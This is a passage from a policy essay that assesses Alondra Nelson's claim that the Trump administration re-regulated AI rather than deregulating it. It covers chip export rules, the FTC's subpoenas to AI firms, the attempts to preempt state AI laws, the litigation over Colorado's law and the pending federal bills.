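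A legal answer to her complaint about comments is that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which created notice and comment, exempts grants, loans and contracts, so officials need not consult the public on each deal. Biden's officials did not do so when they awarded Intel its subsidies, but they did publish the criteria before companies applied. In 2025 nobody published criteria for choosing which companies the government should part-own.

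### Where formal regulation has returned

Two federal actions in late 2026 fit the thesis less well. One, a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to run Nvidia chips without importing them.

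This is regulation in the textbook sense, with a published text and a duty that applies to everyone in the same position. It does poorly on Nelson's other tests. An interim final rule takes effect first, and officials usually take comments afterwards. The export control statute exempts such rules from the normal duty to consult and from most ordinary court review. Biden's Commerce Department used the same kind of rule for its main chip controls in October 2022, so Trump did not create this gap in accountability.

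The second action came from the FTC. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

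Investigations do not go through public comment, and the public learnt of this one months after it began. Court review is much stronger than in the Intel deal, because a company can refuse a subpoena and the FTC must then ask a federal judge to enforce it. The commission is relying on its old power over unfair and deceptive practices, as Nelson recommended in *The Bridge*. In July 2025 the White House worried that the FTC's cases would burden AI companies, but fifteen months later the FTC was demanding those companies' safety records. The FTC may be less independent because Trump removed its two Democratic members in March 2025, but in this case control has moved back to a formal regulator.

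Courts have reviewed some of the informal instruments too. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* lists the use of language models in autonomous weapons among the central questions in that dispute. The US Chamber of Commerce also sued over the $100,000 visa fee, but a judge ruled for the government in December 2025. Nelson's statement that there is no judicial review is therefore too strong, though review comes after the decision and usually only when a company or trade group can afford to sue.

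The White House's newest AI body fits her account better. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). A president can set up such a group without consulting anyone, and intelligence officials do much of their work in secret. But a task force cannot bind companies by itself, so its importance will depend on what agencies do with its advice.

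### Whether "regulation" is the right word

Nelson does not quite object to Trump's use of subsidies and export controls in itself, an objection that Biden's record would make awkward. On the panel she said that both administrations understood how far AI depends on minerals and other physical resources. According to Das Goetheanum, she accepts in her article that countries always pursue industrial policy, and is concerned with whether they do it openly. By that standard the two presidents look much alike on chip exports and rather different on taking shares in companies.

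Her vocabulary is a bigger problem. In the same talk she described the new instruments as steering, governance, regulation and "hyper reregulation". Governments have always decided whom to admit to the country and what research to fund. If every such choice counts as regulating AI, no government could ever deregulate it. Using the word this broadly also blurs a difference that matters to the people the Blueprint was meant to protect. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty hiring program gains nothing from the government's shares in Intel. For that person, the lost EEOC advice and weaker enforcement are deregulation in the ordinary sense, as critics such as Branch and colleagues said.

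The argument is stronger as a claim about control. The administration has loosened many rules that protect the public from AI while increasing its influence over the companies that make AI and AI chips. Nelson's concession about the agencies is consistent with this reading, but her title is not. The supporters' account has the opposite weakness, because it covers the barriers the plan removes but omits the export controls and purchasing terms it adds.

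Nelson does not expect Congress to fix this. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), an Oxford podcast, she said that AI needs regulation but that she doubted the United States would get it. She put more hope in public pressure, because the public is distrustful and companies need it to adopt their products. She also described how her White House team consulted people on the Blueprint, keeping two hours free every Tuesday for anyone who wanted to talk, including rabbis and high-school students. No law required those meetings, so officials were free to ignore what they heard, just as Trump's officials were free to ignore the comments on the Action Plan.

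By October 2026 Nelson was examining the ideas behind such policies. In her conversation with Hendrix and Tucker she asked who gets to build the future, and began with the manifesto of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel helped to launch. Its writers lament inventions that never arrived, such as a 1958 Ford concept car meant to run on a small nuclear reactor, and Nelson reads them as blaming a loss of nerve. The administration's account of red tape is similar, but it blames timid officials rather than inventors. Both accounts largely overlook the possibility that some inventions stall for good reasons, such as Ford's lack of a reactor small and safe enough to put in the car.

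## The attempt to override state AI laws

Nelson opened her *Science* article with preemption. When Trump announced the December 2025 order on social media, he complained about rules and approval processes in fifty states. Nelson wrote that he was overriding the states' authority over AI and presenting this as removing bureaucratic obstacles. Technical.ly's *The state of state AI* quotes her argument that the administration "is concentrating governmental power at the federal level".

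In *Constitution Breakdown #9*, a spring 2026 episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, Nelson explained why states should regulate AI. By then, several of the federal protections she had worked on were gone, leaving more for state laws to cover.

### How federal law displaces state law

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor who co-hosts the series, explained the doctrine before Nelson joined. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, gives federal law priority over conflicting state law. The Articles of Confederation, the country's previous constitution, had no such clause, and some state courts declined to apply federal law.

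Congress can expressly preempt state law on a subject by saying so in a statute. Often a statute is silent, and courts must decide whether it preempts state law by implication. They may find that a subject such as foreign policy leaves no room for the states, that nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or that the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

If Congress barred employers from recording job applicants' race while a state required them to test their hiring software for racial disparities, an employer could hardly obey both laws, and the federal law would probably override the state law. If Congress required one test a year and the state required two, an employer could obey both by running two, and both laws would probably stand.

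Courts therefore usually need a federal law to compare with the state's, and an executive order does not supply one. Congress has passed no general AI statute, which leaves little for a state law to conflict with. The administration could instead argue that a state law violates the Constitution, for example by restricting free speech. A court can strike down such a law whether or not Congress has acted.

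### The moratorium

The House Republicans' version of the 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. Senators then revised the text several times, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* recounts. They renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and exempted generally applicable laws, which cover everyone whether or not they use AI. They also cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that accepted new money from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband networks. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, warned that one revision probably put the programme's whole $42.5 billion at stake, not only the $500 million that senators were adding.

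Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, cosponsored the five-year compromise and then turned against it. She feared it would let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She said "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Its supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

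The moratorium fits Nelson's description poorly. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it would have eliminated nearly all AI-specific state regulation and "replaced it with nothing". The federal government would have gained no new rules to enforce, so much of the power the states lost would have passed to companies. Nelson answered in the podcast that companies would still face federal tariffs, visa fees and government shareholders. That is true, but those measures do little for the people state AI laws protect.

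### Pressure through money and lawsuits

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House tried a softer method in the Action Plan. The plan said that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It defined neither term. The Carnegie Endowment described this as a more limited version of preemption. Strictly speaking, it is not preemption, because the state laws stay in force, though states could lose federal money for keeping them. Agencies also have limited room to impose such conditions on their own, since the power to attach conditions to federal grants comes from Congress.

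Trump's December 2025 order added lawsuits to the effort by telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and states with such laws would lose eligibility for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. Trump also told two advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a federal law preempting state ones. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, their proposal had to spare state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchases of AI. The child safety exception addressed one of Blackburn's complaints.

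Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right, and the point also applies to Nelson's article. She called the policy "federal preemption", but Trump had only ordered officials to seek it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the order, that states were increasingly legislating on AI.

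### What happened to Colorado's law

The December 2025 order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Legislators passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and similar matters. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) lists employers' main duties as a risk management programme, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures. A Denver company that scored job applicants with software would have had to check regularly whether the scores were discriminatory.

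Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law, and the Justice Department joined on 24 April. The department argued mainly that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported. There was no federal AI statute for the law to conflict with. Gibson's summary of the case, *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), gives the reasoning that companies that fear liability will adjust their systems' results by race or sex. Trump's objection to disparate-impact law is similar.

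The answer is similar too, because a duty to take reasonable care does not require equal results. But Colorado's legislators also exempted software used to increase diversity by widening an applicant pool. That gave the government a stronger argument, since the law treated some uses of race more leniently than others.

No court decided the question. The parties, including Colorado's own attorney general, asked for a pause in enforcement, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that companies must follow from 1 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the new law as based on notice, and EPIC complained that it "removes many important safety and testing requirements". PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) was more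 favorable, saying that legislators had shifted their focus from the technology to its results. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state attorney general published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, and that xAI's suit was still pending.

The three federal routes would affect the two versions of the law differently.

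| Route | Colorado's 2024 law | The replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version | No enforcement for ten years | Probably the same, because it singles out automated decisions |
| Moratorium, late Senate version | Five-year pause if Colorado took the new broadband money | Probably the same |
| Action Plan | Stays in force, but Colorado could lose some federal AI funding | Stays in force, and has a better claim to be "prudent" |
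| December 2025 order | Stays in force unless a court blocks it, with leftover broadband money at risk | The same, but harder to attack in court |

The last entry follows from the Justice Department's argument. A company that tells an applicant about its software does not have to change the software's scores, so it has less reason to calibrate them by race or sex.

Federal pressure may have sped up Colorado's rewrite of its law, which came five weeks after xAI sued. But state officials already had doubts about the law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Polis and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had both worried about a "state-by-state patchwork", and that legislators had already postponed the law after failing to agree on amendments. If the lawsuit was decisive, the administration got much of what it wanted without preempting state law. That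 would fit Nelson's account of informal federal power better than the moratorium does.

### Where matters stand in the courts and Congress

The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for listing onerous state AI laws, and Jenner & Block reported in its May newsletter that the list had still not appeared. On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comment on a policy statement that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's by implication wherever the two conflict. The FTC argues that federal law forbids deception, so a state may not make a company distort truthful output. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the law the FTC used as its example. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. That is too broad, because a valid federal rule can sometimes preempt state law, but a policy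 statement is not a rule and courts need not follow it.

xAI has also challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. A federal judge refused to block the ban on 4 September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed. Its claim rests on free speech, so even a victory would say little about preemption.

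In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Some free-market critics shared Nelson's view. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* objected that federal bodies would gain larger roles while the states lost theirs. It also criticised a draft bill by Blackburn that would have the White House budget office enforce political neutrality in AI contracts. Nelson's thesis is much more convincing for plans like these, which remove state rules and add federal ones.

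The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. In June they had circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing risk, accept independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. States could not add substantive obligations for developers on those three subjects. They would keep their general laws, protections for children, and rules for companies that use AI, so most of Colorado's new law would probably survive.

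A September draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

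Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Trahan now wants "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could protect people more. Trump can veto such a bill, and it would leave much of the variation between states that he objects to. Broadband Breakfast also asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Colorado shows that this could be hard to decide, because a law that requires strict testing and one that requires clear notice protect people in different ways.

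### Nelson's case for the states

Nelson told Joh and her co-host, Roman Mars, that states are closer to the harms. State legislators hear from parents whose children appear in fake nude images and from people refused a mortgage by an algorithm. She contrasted this with social media, where Congress did little and the courts stepped in years later. One plaintiff in a recent case against Meta was a child when the harm occurred and about 20 when the case was decided.

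She also called the states "laboratories of democracy". California and New York had required companies to disclose more about their systems, Texas had prohibited only intentional discrimination by AI, and Colorado had attempted one broad law. She said nobody yet knows which approach works best, so the states should finish putting their laws into practice and find out. Over time, the successful approaches would push Congress towards a national policy.

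Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, so nobody will learn whether the original would have reduced discrimination or merely produced paperwork. Nelson's argument supports letting such experiments run, but states can also abandon them, and companies have a strong incentive to press for that before there are any results.

Nelson's claim that distrust of AI crosses party lines is well supported. She has followed proposals in Republican states that borrow from the Blueprint. A bill in Oklahoma contained all five of the Blueprint's principles but failed. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that she said included them too. Technical.ly cites an Echelon Insights poll of 1,022 registered voters in which nearly three in five opposed a moratorium on state AI laws.

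In an ideal country, Nelson would want "one law" at the federal level, and she thinks the federal government should deal with the most advanced AI systems. She said that someone must be able to block the release of such a system if it lacks certain controls, turn it off, or limit how long it runs and how much data it can reach. She wants companies to test ordinary products before release for obvious uses and misuses, including fraud and sexual images, and to discuss the risks with an independent body.

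She suggested that Congress had perhaps passed no technology law since the Communications Decency Act of 1996, but it passed a children's online privacy law in 1998. In May 2025, Trump also signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption first cite the number of state bills. State legislators proposed more than 1,200 AI-related laws in 2025 and passed over 180, according to *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute argues that AI involves interstate commerce and speech far more than older technologies did. Because the count includes every kind of AI-related law, it overstates the burden on any one company, but more than 180 new laws in a year is still a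 lot for a small firm to read.

Frazier and Thierer make a more serious argument in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, where they accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, and a separate version for each state would be expensive. The strictest large state can therefore set the standard for people in Texas, who have no vote in California. This complaint is similar to Nelson's objection to federal decisions that the public cannot influence.

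She said the burden of AI laws is "a bit overstated" because companies already deal with different state laws on insurance, employment, privacy and consumer protection. This is persuasive for rules about how businesses use AI, since an employer can give notice to applicants in Colorado and not in Utah. It is less persuasive for rules about how developers build a model, because they cannot easily build it differently for each state. She also did not discuss whether small firms can afford the compliance costs that large ones can.

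In the interview, Nelson had no answer to the objection that large states end up setting rules for everyone, and one of her examples supports it. She mentioned that Clearview AI had kept selling its facial recognition database despite a strict Illinois law on biometric data. But in 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing to stop selling the database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. This is the kind of nationwide effect from one state's law that Frazier and Thierer describe, though many people would welcome it in this case.

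Not all conservatives accept the argument for uniformity. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, though suspicious of most regulation, calls the states laboratories of democracy and considers federal preemption followed by federal regulation worse than a patchwork of state laws. Vice President Vance had argued that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). But Florida's proposal and Blackburn's reversal show that progressive states account for little of the resistance.

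Others would accept preemption once something replaces the state laws. *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap* (2026), a commentary in Route Fifty, objects to overriding state laws before the country has a strong and enforceable national framework, and Blackburn gave much the same reason for her vote. The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours light regulation, wants Congress to preempt state rules on how developers design and train models but to leave general consumer protection laws alone. Its model is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, an awkward choice because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the act prevented states from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements.

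Nuclear power, one of the precedents the Carnegie Endowment raises, has a clearer division of authority. Only the federal government regulates radiation safety, while states may decide whether a plant makes economic sense. Nelson's remarks suggest a similar split, with the federal government responsible for the most advanced systems and the states for more local harms. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this arrangement. But Nelson did not say whether states could add stricter rules for advanced AI once a federal law existed. Trahan's proposed floor would allow them to, while the Senate draft would not.
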